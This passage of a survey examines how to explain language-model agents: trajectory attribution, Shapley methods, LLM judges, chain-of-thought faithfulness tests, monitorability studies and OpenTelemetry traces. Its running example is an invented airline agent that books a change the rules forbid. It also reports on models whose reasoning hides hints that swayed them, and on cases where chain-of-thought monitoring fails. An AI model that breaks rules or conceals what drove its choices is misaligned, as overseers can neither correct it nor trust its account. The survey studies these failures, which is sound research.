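A language-model agent lacks the hand-written model that makes planners easier to explain, but most of what it takes in and produces is text, which people can read more easily than the pixels of a game screen. Methods developed for loan applications and photographs can explain each of the agent's actions as a single prediction, but these explanations often leave out the mistake that someone is trying to find.

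### From one output to a whole run

A lending model computes y = f(x), where x is the completed application and y is the risk. Chaduvula and colleagues write an agent's trajectory as

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, sₙ)

Here sₜ is the agent's internal state at step t, such as its plan and notes, aₜ is its action, and oₜ is what it observes as a result. If the action is a database search, the observation is the search result. Success or failure depends on the whole sequence, so a run can fail even when its last action follows sensibly from the earlier steps.

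Each step still contains a prediction. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, write it as

aₜ = π(· | Hₜ), where Hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

In this notation, o₀ is the initial request, π is the policy, here the language model, and Hₜ is the history available to it. An explanation method can treat Hₜ as the input and the action aₜ as the output. But the agent produces much of Hₜ itself, so an earlier mistake becomes part of the input, and the method treats it the same way as correct information.

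Zhu and colleagues describe how an agent's misperception at one step can limit its reasoning two steps later, affect its choice of tool after four steps and cause a visible failure after seven. Explaining the step where the failure appears shows why the agent acted as it did there, but not why the run went wrong.

### A forbidden booking

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move her Friday flight to Saturday, and mentions that she has changed this kind of ticket before. The agent then takes five steps:

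1. It looks up her ticket. The record states that the fare does not allow changes.
2. It writes in its notes that the ticket can be changed.
3. It searches for Saturday flights and finds a seat.
4. It tells the customer the price, and she accepts.
5. It books the Saturday flight, which the airline's rules forbid.

To explain the booking, software can measure how its probability depends on each part of the history. One method reveals the parts in order and records how the probability changes as each one appears. Another, called leave-one-out, starts with the full history and removes one part at a time. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

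| Part of the history | Probability of the booking once this part appears | Probability if only this part is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Step 1: record forbids changes | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Step 2: note allows changes | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Step 3: list of Saturday flights | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Step 4: customer accepts the price | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Both methods usually compare logarithms of probabilities, so they measure each step's effect as a ratio. Revealing the note multiplies the probability by ten, more than any other step does, so the first method ranks the note highest. Leave-one-out ranks the list of flights highest, because removing it divides the full probability of 0.90 by 18, while removing the note divides it by only six. Both calculations are correct. The agent relied on the note, but it was also unlikely to book the flight without first finding it in the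 list.

Neither ranking shows that the note is false. Someone has to compare it with the fare record to find that out, and leave-one-out gives little reason to check the record, since removing it barely changes the probability. A low score normally suggests that a passage is irrelevant, but in this run the agent should have acted on the fare record and didn't.

An explanation of step 5 alone could make the booking look justified, because a seat was available, the customer had accepted the price, and the notes listed the change as allowed. To find out why the note was wrong, a developer would have to explain step 2 as a separate prediction. That explanation might point to the customer's remark that she had changed such tickets before, but only a developer who already suspected the note would think to look for it.

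Explaining every step is feasible for a run this short. But some recorded runs contain 97 parts, and ranking everything that came before each part would produce 4,656 scores. The developer would still need another way to tell which outputs were mistakes.

Removing part of a history can also create a situation that would not have occurred. Without the note, the agent would probably have told the customer that her ticket could not be changed, and the history would contain no list of flights and no accepted price. Leave-one-out deletes the note but keeps the list and the accepted price, so it underestimates how much the note mattered. SHAP's marginal version can similarly create impossible cases, such as a 19-year-old applicant with thirty years of employment. *CausalFlow* (2026) avoids this problem by replacing a step and running every later step again.

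### Searching the history for causes

Attribution can still reveal influences that are hard to spot by reading. Qian and colleagues built eight example runs using Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta. In one, a family's financial assistant had instructions to be extremely frugal. The user ignored its advice, bought an expensive gaming laptop and later reported that it had helped him earn $800. He then asked about a $1,000 office chair, and the assistant recommended it. Nothing had failed, so no error message appeared. The attribution pointed to the user's report, and within it to the sentence about the $800.

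The method finds the influential parts of the history by revealing them in order, then scores each sentence in those parts. One score measures how much less likely the action becomes without the sentence. The other compares the action's probability given only that sentence with its probability given the history up to that part. The probability given that history cancels out when the two are added, which leaves

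score = log p(action | sentence alone) − log p(action | history without the sentence)

A sentence therefore ranks highly if it makes the action likely by itself and the rest of the history does not.

To test the scores, five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to the action. In 94% of cases, the top-ranked sentence was one that all five had marked. This is evidence that the scores are plausible but not that they are faithful, because the five people did not know what had driven the model. The method also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to its actions, which customers of a closed commercial model often can't obtain.

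Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, tried both ways of scoring a history on 1,349 runs. Each run had a label that identified one earlier part as the main cause of a particular behaviour. The table shows how often each method ranked that part first:

| Behaviour | Revealing parts in order | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent carries out the user's task | 62% | 37% |
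| The agent does something unsafe | 34% | 54% |
| The agent refuses an unsafe request | 15% | 70% |

The better method depends on the behaviour, so a developer who picks one in advance may pick the wrong one. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out also did worse when the cause was further back. It ranked the labelled cause first in 85% of runs when the cause came immediately before the action, but in only 37% when it came earlier. Guessing would do much worse than 37%, since these runs contained 9 to 22 parts on average, depending on their source. The airline agent's false note is three steps before the booking, so it is one of the harder cases.

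The labels are uncertain. A language model helped write and check them, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs allow other plausible explanations. In the airline example, one reviewer might name the note as the main cause of the booking, while another might name the customer's remark that led to the note.

### One action, several questions

Explanations of single predictions fall short partly because "Why did the agent do this?" can mean several things, as Miller found with human explanations. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. An auditor who asks which policy governed the cancellation needs to see the airline's rules, while one who asks where the agent got the reservation number needs to see the customer's first message. A single ranking of the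 items in the agent's history mixes the two answers.

Their software also takes the auditor's question as input. It compares the agent's action with an alternative that lacks the detail the auditor is asking about, such as a cancellation without that reservation number. It then uses gradients to find the parts of the history that favour the real action over the alternative, and gives more weight to words related to the question. For the forbidden booking, an auditor could ask separately why the agent treated the change as allowed and where it got the flight number.

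Liu and colleagues tested this on recorded runs by replacing a question with one about another aspect of the same action. The correct source for the original question usually dropped in the ranking. The average of 1 divided by its rank, which is 1 if the source always comes first, fell from 0.67 to 0.36. The ranking therefore depended on the question as well as the action.

The method also takes less compute than leave-one-out and similar methods. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass through a model for each question, whereas they needed between about 41 and 64 passes. A combination of three small models found the correct source for only 64.5% of the questions, though this was better than the 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the commercial models that were asked directly.

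The gradients come from these small models, not from the model that took the action. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to show what caused the action inside the acting model. This hardly matters when an auditor can check the software's answer against the record. For example, if the software reports that the flight number came from the search at step 3, she can look at the search result. But she can't check in the same way whether the agent wrote its false note because of the customer's remark.

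### Can Shapley values divide credit within an agent?

Zhu and colleagues have a more basic objection to using SHAP on agents. They argue that an agent's perception, planning, reasoning and tool use depend on one another so closely that most of the combinations SHAP has to evaluate are "either undefined or trivially unsuccessful". For example, a combination without perception leaves the agent with nothing to reason about.

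A small calculation shows which half of this claim holds. Take an agent with two indispensable parts, a language model and a booking tool. Together they complete a permitted booking, which counts as 1. Either part alone fails, which counts as 0, and so does having neither. The Shapley value averages what each part adds over both orders of arrival:

| Order | Language model adds | Booking tool adds |
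|---|---|---|
| Language model first | 0 | 1 |
| Booking tool first | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values exist and add up to 1. They require only a number for every combination of parts; the parts don't have to be interchangeable or contribute independently. The developer can assign zero to any combination that fails, including one that crashes because a part is missing.

But Zhu and colleagues are right that the result is useless. In every successful run, two indispensable parts get one half each, and ten get one tenth each, so a developer could write down these values without looking at the agent.

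In a failed run, the values are even less informative. The complete agent and every smaller combination of its parts score 0, so each part gets a value of zero. In the forbidden booking, every part would get zero whether the fault lay in the language model, the notes or the ticket database.

The objection applies only to parts that an agent can't work without. Most agents have several tools they don't need for a given task, and a history with many passages that can be deleted. Researchers can remove these and see how the agent's behavior changes, if they have the budget to run it many times.

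### Shapley values for tools

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) applies Shapley values to an agent's tools. It first runs the agent with all its tools and saves the answer. It then runs the agent with different subsets of tools and measures how similar each new answer is in meaning to the saved one. The Shapley formula uses these similarities in place of the model's output, so a tool scores highly if the answer changes a lot without it.

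The agent in the experiments had up to eight tools, including a calculator, a stock-price service and a music player. When the task was to calculate (5 + 6) × 3, the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98 in three repetitions. In another experiment, Horovicz added four irrelevant tools to three useful ones. The tool needed for the task scored 0.53 on average and ranked first for six of seven requests, while the irrelevant tools averaged 0.07.

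These are sensible results for easy cases, in which most people could guess the right tool from the request. Horovicz also reports a faithfulness test in which removing the highest-scoring tool reduced the answer's similarity to the original by 0.67, while removing the lowest-scoring one reduced it by 0.05. But the scores are calculated from such reductions, including the effect of removing each tool on its own, so this result was almost guaranteed.

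Eight tools have 256 possible combinations, and AgentSHAP ran about 130 of them to explain one answer. Sampling half of the combinations of 20 tools would take more than 500,000 runs, so a developer would have to use a much smaller sample and accept less certain scores. Each run is a complete attempt at the task, so an airline would need a simulated booking system to avoid making real bookings.

AgentSHAP scores the set of available tools and ignores the order in which the agent calls them. It covers single requests, not longer conversations. It measures similarity to the agent's original answer, whether or not that answer was right.

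These limits would matter for the forbidden booking. The flight search and the booking tool would probably score highly, because the agent could not have made the booking without them. The ticket lookup might score close to zero, because the agent ignored the result. Horovicz suggests using low scores to identify tools that developers could remove to save money, but removing the ticket lookup would take away the agent's only source for the rule it broke.

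Researchers can apply the same idea to steps instead of tools. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) regenerates a step of a failed run, measures how the outcomes change, and uses Shapley values to account for interactions between steps. Its validation used artificial cases with known causes, so its accuracy on ordinary failures is still unknown.

### A classifier and two agents

Chaduvula and colleagues tried to compare older methods, such as SHAP and LIME, with an approach designed for agents. They started with a task that suits the older methods, classifying job advertisements by whether they were for information technology (IT) jobs. Words such as "software" counted towards IT, while words such as "accounting" counted against it.

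They measured how stable the explanations were when the input changed slightly. The correlation was 0.86 for a logistic regression and 0.61 for a small neural network, where 1 would mean that the features stayed in the same order of importance. The logistic regression did better, but it also needs a separate explanation less. Even a stable explanation can be unfaithful to the model, since a method can return the same wrong ranking every time.

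The agents attempted tasks from two existing test sets. TAU-bench Airline simulates customer service, and the agent can search for flights, rebook customers and cancel reservations. AssistantBench tasks require finding information on the web. An agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini attempted 50 airline tasks, and one based on GPT-4.1 attempted 33 web tasks.

Another language model, GPT-5, then read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had violated any of six requirements, such as choosing suitable tools and keeping consistent track of the situation. It was not given the official result of the task. It would probably have flagged the forbidden booking for inconsistent tracking, because the agent's note contradicts the fare record.

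In the airline tasks, the judge found violations in these shares of the runs:

| Requirement | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps consistent track of the situation | 52.6% | 19.4% |
| Acts in line with the user's goal | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Follows a coherent plan | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| Notices errors and recovers from them | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| Chooses suitable tools | 26.3% | 29.0% |
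| Uses tools correctly | 31.6% | 45.2% |

Inconsistent tracking was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Incorrect tool use, however, was more common in successful runs. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the judge was flagging minor mistakes that agents could recover from, or that the flagged agents were attempting more complex things.

According to the paper's summary, inconsistent tracking "reduces success probability by 49%". This is a relative figure. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of the runs flagged for inconsistent tracking and 73.5% of the other runs, a difference of 36 percentage points. The word "reduces" is also too strong, because difficult tasks might cause both the inconsistent tracking and the failure. Chaduvula and colleagues write later in the paper that their method mainly supports conclusions about correlation, not causation.

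### How strong is this evidence?

The paper's figures for the airline tasks don't match. Its overview lists 28 successes and 22 failures, but its percentages for inconsistent tracking fit 31 successes and 19 failures, with the judge flagging 6 of the successes and 10 of the failures. Three runs therefore seem to be counted as failures in the overview and as successes in the percentages. This wouldn't reverse the main finding, but it matters because the finding depends on just 16 flagged runs.

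The difference could also be due to chance. If inconsistent tracking had nothing to do with failure, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. But Chaduvula and colleagues compared six requirements, which made a chance finding more likely, and a simple correction for this raises the figure to about 16%. The link between losing track and failing is plausible, but 50 runs are too few to establish it.

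The results for the web tasks are much weaker, because the agent succeeded in only 2 of 33 attempts (6%, although the same overview gives its accuracy as 17.39%). The judge found unsuitable tool choices in 15 of the 31 failed runs and in neither of the successful ones, and Chaduvula and colleagues call this kind of failure "decisive". But if the two successes had fallen among the runs at random, both would have been among the 18 runs without this flag 29% of the time.

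Chaduvula and colleagues also analyzed the airline runs with SHAP. They turned the judge's six verdicts on each run into yes-or-no features, trained a logistic regression to predict success from them, and applied SHAP to that model. The most important features were acting in line with the user's goal (0.47), keeping track of the situation (0.42) and using tools correctly (0.42). The other three scored 0.12 or less.

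These scores explain how the logistic regression, a small statistical model, used GPT-5's assessments to predict results. They contain no information about how o4-mini chose an action. Chaduvula and colleagues say much the same, and conclude that SHAP can summarise many runs but can't locate the fault in a single run.

The experiment could not have led to any other conclusion, because SHAP's only inputs were six verdicts on each run, with none of the run's steps. The experiment also didn't test SHAP, LIME or leave-one-out on the history before a particular action, which Qian's and Chen's teams did. It therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that attribution can't reliably diagnose an agent's failures, but the paper also makes a good argument for that claim based on trajectories.

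The judge's accuracy is also unknown. Chaduvula and colleagues report that its verdicts consistently locate breakdowns, but they did not check the verdicts against faults confirmed by people. They acknowledge that using a language model as a judge introduces subjectivity. A verdict of "inconsistent tracking" would point a developer towards the agent's false note, which an explanation of step 5 might not do, but she still wouldn't know why the agent wrote the note.

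A fairer comparison would use faults that researchers planted, as Greydanus and colleagues did when they gave some game-playing agents hidden hints. For example, researchers could insert a false note into some airline runs and leave others unchanged, then count how often the judge and an attribution method each found the note and how often each raised a false alarm.

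## Can an agent's stated reasoning serve as its explanation?

A developer who wants to know why the airline's agent wrote a false note could start by reading its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many language models write in ordinary language before they answer or act. The agent might have written, "The customer has changed this kind of ticket before, so the fare must allow changes."

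Stated reasoning looks like the explanation XAI researchers wanted. It gives reasons in words, as MYCIN did, and nobody has to choose a baseline or fit a second model. It also comes before the action, unlike the account Claude gave of its sum when asked afterwards. Many researchers accept it as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against this, looked at 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought in building models or datasets. It estimates that 244 also treated the reasoning as a way to make models interpretable. The share was higher in medical AI (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27), though these are small samples.

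A language model's chain of thought is less closely connected to its answer than MYCIN's displayed rules were to its conclusions. The model computes each new piece of text from all the text before it, so it computes the answer from both the original request and its own reasoning. The reasoning can shape the answer, but the request can also shape it directly.

Stated reasoning can fail as an explanation in two ways. It may omit something that influenced the model, for example if the airline agent writes "the fare allows changes" and never mentions the customer's remark. Or the request may determine the answer before the model reasons, so that the reasoning only justifies it, just as the bank cited debts when its model had relied on the postcode.

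### The hint test

Researchers can test a model's stated reasoning for omissions by planting a reason for an answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these swayed language models' answers even though the models' reasoning never mentioned them.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a later version of the test on 12 models from nine developers. All are reasoning models, which means that their developers trained them to write long chains of thought, and all are open-weight, so anyone can download them. The test has four steps:

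1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the number of cases that pass step 4 divided by the number that remain after step 3. Young used 498 questions on general academic subjects and graduate-level science. In 41,832 runs, the five kinds of written hint changed the answer 10,276 times. A sixth kind, which only reordered the options, rarely changed it.

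Reading 10,276 chains of thought by hand would take too long, so Young had other language models do it, in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach the answer. In the other, software searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement, and a panel of three models judged the rest. The table shows the faithfulness rate by each method:

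| Model | Phrases, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
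| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Claude judged that in about 30% of cases overall, the models left out a hint that had changed their answer. Larger models were not reliably better.

The choice of judge strongly affects the results. Qwen3.5-27B comes first by one method and seventh by the other. For the professor hint, the phrase search and panel gave 97.3% across all models, but Claude gave 53.9%. Apparently, most models mentioned the professor, but many then argued for the answer as if the professor's opinion had played no part. Young did not have people label any cases, so we have no independent way to tell which judge was more accurate.

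Results also vary between versions of the test. In 2025, Chen and other researchers at Anthropic found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 is almost twice as high. He suggests this is because his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition, and the model may have changed between the studies. A rate from one study is therefore not a fixed property of a model, so a company can't use it to work out how often its own agent omits something important.

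The differences between hints may be more informative than the averages. Claude judged that models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of those claiming that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. Young describes this as a contrast between rule-breaking and social pressure. If it holds for agents, a chain of thought would tend to leave out influences like the customer's remark that she had changed such tickets before.

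The final answer may mention the hint even less often than the reasoning does. Young searched each separately for key words and found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and zero. He suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. Another possible explanation is that the instructions asked for exactly one option, which left little reason to discuss anything else. In either case, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. The developers of several leading commercial models also show only a summary of the reasoning, so outsiders can't run the test on the original text.

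Reasoning models seem to be an improvement on older ones. *Inference time compute more faithful*, an early version of the test, found that they mentioned the planted cues more often. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* gives the reasoning model QwQ 32B a score of 81.7% when the cue is a professor's suggestion, compared with 43.9% for the larger, non-reasoning Qwen 2.5 72B. It also objects that earlier tests counted a model as faithful whenever it kept its correct answer, although many models didn't mention the cue in those cases either. That objection is weaker, since a model that ignored a cue may have had nothing to report.

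### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model's computation is spread over many parts of a network, so any account of it in a few paragraphs has to leave things out. They found that chains of thought that failed the hint test often passed other measures of faithfulness, and for some models more than half did. With a larger computing budget, the share of chains of thought that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings.

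They also found that a hint can change a model's answer by shaping its reasoning, even when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write a chemical argument for option C, and the argument then leads it to choose C. The argument helped produce the answer, but it is an incomplete explanation because the model would have argued for a different option if nobody had mentioned the professor.

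This is a fair criticism of any study that treats a missing hint as proof that the reasoning played no part. It is a weaker defence of the chain of thought as an explanation, because the person asking usually wants to know which influence made the difference. If the loan applicant's postcode led the model to write about her debts, the debts may well have contributed to the decision, but she needs to know about the postcode. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing hint is not enough to show that a chain of thought is unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful.

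### When a model has to write things down

Most hints in these tests are easy to use. A model can take in "the answer is C" without needing to write about it, so the omission may reveal little about harder tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a reason to expect the written reasoning to reveal more on those tasks. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed number of layers. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in at the first layer. The chain of thought then serves as working memory that a person can also read.

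METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It chose difficult maths problems with whole-number answers, so that guessing would almost never work, and kept those that a model got wrong in all ten attempts. It then added clues to the problems. If the model now answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue.

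The 131 clues ranged from trivial to complicated. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The researchers asked each model to solve each clue immediately, without written reasoning, and measured how likely it was to give the right number. If the probability was 1% or less, they classed the clue as needing a chain of thought.

They examined 21,272 runs with such clues from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. The model plausibly failed both to show its steps and to mention the clue in only three runs, and even those may have been labelling errors.

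That number depends on a generous definition. METR counted reasoning as faithful if it either acknowledged the clue or contained every major step of working it out. METR's example is an imaginary model that gets the clue "7 + 8 * 2", writes that it saw the multiplication in a dream, and then correctly works out 23. This counts as faithful because all the arithmetic is there, even though the dream is invented. When METR required the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complicated clues.

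The researchers also tested whether a reader could tell that a model had used a clue. They gave another language model, OpenAI's o3, the maths problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It correctly classified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that had not. It did almost as well with trivial clues that the reasoning often omitted, perhaps because the reasoning lacked the steps of a real solution.

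A detector this good could help a company decide which runs to inspect, but it would raise many false alarms if clue use were rare. If one run in a hundred used a clue, 10,000 runs would produce about 99 correct alarms and 376 false ones. The detector also tested for only one behavior, which the researchers had chosen in advance, whereas a developer who asks why an agent failed often doesn't know what to look for. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The prompt may have made the models mention the clues unusually often.

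*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes a harder case for METR's argument. A language model had to make difficult medical diagnoses that it could not reach without written reasoning. The patient's sex strongly influenced its answers, but the reasoning almost never mentioned this. The omissions persisted even in the cases where the model needed its chain of thought to reach the answer.

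The two findings are compatible. METR made the clue hard to use, so the model had to write about it. In the medical task, the hard part was presumably weighing the symptoms, while the patient's sex was a simple fact that could change the diagnosis without any working out. Many of the influences that XAI was meant to expose are similarly simple, such as gender, a postcode or a customer's confident remark. Sex can be a legitimate reason for preferring one diagnosis to another, but if the reasoning doesn't mention it, a doctor can't judge whether it was legitimate in that case.

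*Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that models may leave some relevant reasoning unwritten even on hard tasks, and that future models may not need to write down their reasoning at all.

### Does the action follow from the reasoning?

Researchers can test whether an agent's stated reasoning affects its actions by replacing that reasoning. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes experiments with two small Qwen models acting as agents that move files. The researchers built pairs of histories in which the same file ended up locked in one and unlocked in the other. In one set of pairs, an agent using its own reasoning moved the locked file 4 times and the unlocked file 37 times. When the researchers gave it the locked history with the reasoning it had written for the unlocked one, it moved the locked file 39 times. When the reasoning stayed the same, switching the history changed the action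 in at most two pairs.

In this task, the agent followed its reasoning even when the history contradicted it, so the reasoning was not just a justification for a decision that the history had already settled. The airline agent may have done the same when it trusted its note over the fare record.

But text that drives an action doesn't necessarily explain it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents moving around simple grids described in text. These agents' actions also followed reasoning that the researchers had transplanted from other decisions. Yet changes in an agent's reported beliefs about its surroundings did not consistently explain why it came to prefer a different action.

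Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found a similar gap in agents that play poker. Each agent had to state its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to break even, the rule it was applying and its decision. Claude Haiku 4.5's actions contradicted its stated decisions in only 0.7% of cases, but those decisions were less consistent with the reasons it gave.

In one hand, the agent estimated its chance of winning at 42% and its break-even point at 16.7%. It correctly stated that it should raise if the first figure exceeded the second by more than 5 points, but then only matched the existing bet, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Wang compared the agent's decisions with those of a simple reference strategy and could trace the cause of 653 errors. In a third of these, the agent stated a rule and then departed from it, and in 99.5% of those cases it was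 more cautious than the rule. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut such lapses from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. They made up only 8% of the errors that Wang could trace in another model, DeepSeek-Reasoner.

A reader who accepted the stated rule as the explanation would mispredict this agent, usually by expecting it to be bolder. In this case she could discover the problem from the text alone, because Wang's format makes the agent state the numbers, the rule and the decision separately, and the decision doesn't follow from the other two. Ordinary prose is harder to check. When Wang's software tried to extract the decision from free text, it reported contradictions in 22% to 26% of cases, mostly because it had mistaken options the agent considered and rejected for the decision itself.

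### Reasoning in a team of agents

Some systems divide the work among several agents. In *Thoughts without Thinking*, Manuvinakurike, Moss and colleagues (2025) built such a system at Intel to guide factory technicians and tested it on assembling toy vehicles. One agent plans which others to use, some interpret camera images, one retrieves passages from the instructions, one writes the answer, and one checks it for safety. The researchers compared three small language models with versions trained to write out their reasoning. People and a language model scored the answers from −1 (dangerous) to 1 (correct).

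The reasoning versions gave significantly worse answers. The quality of the reasoning was only weakly related to the quality of the answer, and much of the reasoning was incomplete whether the answer was right or wrong.

In one example, a user asks what the toy truck's dump box is connected to. The reasoning starts with the toy's instructions but soon drifts to what a dump box "typically" is, and the system replies that the box connects to the motor and the clutch, although the toy has no clutch. Manuvinakurike and colleagues suggest that the model fell back on common knowledge about real trucks. The retrieval agent may also have supplied more text than would fit, so that the answering agent relied on its general training. The chain of thought shows where the answer went wrong but can't show which of these was the cause, because a retrieval fault would lie with a different agent. In a system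 with several agents, a user may be reading the reasoning of an agent that faithfully worked through bad material from another.

Manuvinakurike and colleagues conclude that chains of thought give "explanations without explainability" and do not help users understand the system or reach their goals. The study supports only part of this conclusion. It did not measure whether users understood the system better. The models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, which was small even then. The reasoning versions had also been trained differently, so the written reasoning may not be what made their answers worse. Weak reasoning can also be faithful, since a muddled paragraph about clutches is an accurate sign of the model's confusion if it did mistake the toy for a lorry.

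### A model that teaches its user

A user can't steer a chain of thought towards what she doesn't understand. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes "agentic interpretability", a conversation in which a language model works out what the user knows and where she is confused, and uses this to help her understand the model over several turns. "Agentic" refers to the model's active part in the conversation, and the model being explained need not be an AI agent.

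They draw a comparison with a good teacher. In one imagined example, a chess model infers that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. It then introduces a strategy no human has used, names it, sets puzzles and answers questions. In another, a model trained on the whole history of a software project helps developers see patterns they have overlooked. Miller found that people fit explanations to their listener, and this kind of teaching comes closer to that than a list of scores does. It could also fix a flaw in MYCIN, which treated every question separately. But the paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

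Kim and colleagues devote much of their paper to objections. One is that several people can examine and argue about the same saliency map, whereas each user has a different conversation with the model. They reply that the model could write a summary at the end. People could share that summary, but it would not show that the content was true, since it comes from the same model as the conversation.

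Such an explanation is also hard to reproduce. The user's replies are part of the method, so two people who ask about the same decision may get different accounts, and small changes in wording can alter what the model writes. This makes controlled comparisons difficult and studies with people expensive. Kim and colleagues suggest having language models play the user during development, but accept that the final test needs real people. Poor reproducibility is a serious weakness for an auditor, because if she repeats a customer's conversation and gets a different reason, she can't tell whether either reason was faithful.

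The paper also concedes that models do not know why they behave as they do. It suggests that the user and model might find out together, for example by trying further cases. For models that might deceive their users, it recommends that researchers inspect the network directly, or question the model while altering its internal workings and compare its answers with the effects of those changes.

To check whether the teaching has worked, Kim and colleagues propose a test of prediction. Let f(x, y) be some property of an input x and an output y, such as whether the model would rate y as a good response to x. After the conversation, the user gets new examples and predicts the property each time. The researchers compare her predictions, ĉ, with the true values:

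ĉ = f(x, y)?

This test doesn't rely on the model's own account. If the airline's developer still can't predict which fare records the agent will ignore, the lesson has failed, however clear it seemed. Correct predictions would show that she has learned something useful about the agent's behaviour, though possibly not its cause.

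## What can logs, re-runs and model internals explain about an agent?

The airline's developer can investigate the false note without relying on the agent's own account. She can read the software's records of the run, or run the agent again with one thing changed. If she has access to the model itself, she can also examine its internal computations.

### What a trace stores

A trace is the stored record of one run. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes a common format for traces, so one company's monitoring product can read traces from another company's software. The basic unit of a trace is the span, which covers one operation and records when it started and ended. A span can also include a reference to its parent, the larger operation it belongs to.

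OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers creating and running agents, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, tool calls and document searches. In the airline run, the span for the whole run would be the parent, and each model call or tool call would be a child span. If the agent passed the customer to a second agent, that agent's span could be another child, with children of its own.

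The conventions also specify which details the software should keep. For the forbidden booking, they would work out roughly like this:

| Operation | Kept by default | Kept only if the developer opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | Agent's name, model, amount of text processed | Instructions, conversation |
| Step 1: ticket lookup | Tool's name, any error | Ticket number, fare record |
| Step 2: note | Model, amount of text read and written | The history the model read, the note |
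| Step 3: flight search | Tool's name, any error | Date, list of flights |
| Step 5: booking | Tool's name, any error | Flight number, confirmation |

This run looks like a success with the default settings, because every tool worked and nothing produced an error. The fare record and the note that contradicts it are both in the last column. The developer could see that the agent had made a booking but not that the booking broke a rule.

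OpenTelemetry leaves this text out by default because it is often sensitive and takes up a lot of space. It suggests storing the text directly in spans mainly for testing before launch. For live systems, where privacy or volume is a concern, it recommends keeping the text in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the span.

Changes to an agent's memory are harder to classify, because none of the eight types of operation named in the April 2026 version is a memory update. If the airline's agent saves its notes with a tool, the update appears as a tool call. Otherwise, the note appears only as part of the model's output.

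The conventions are still unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in five successive versions, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's supplier. The project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release as of 21 August, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). For now, two products may describe the same run differently, and an update can break existing searches.

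### What a trace can't show

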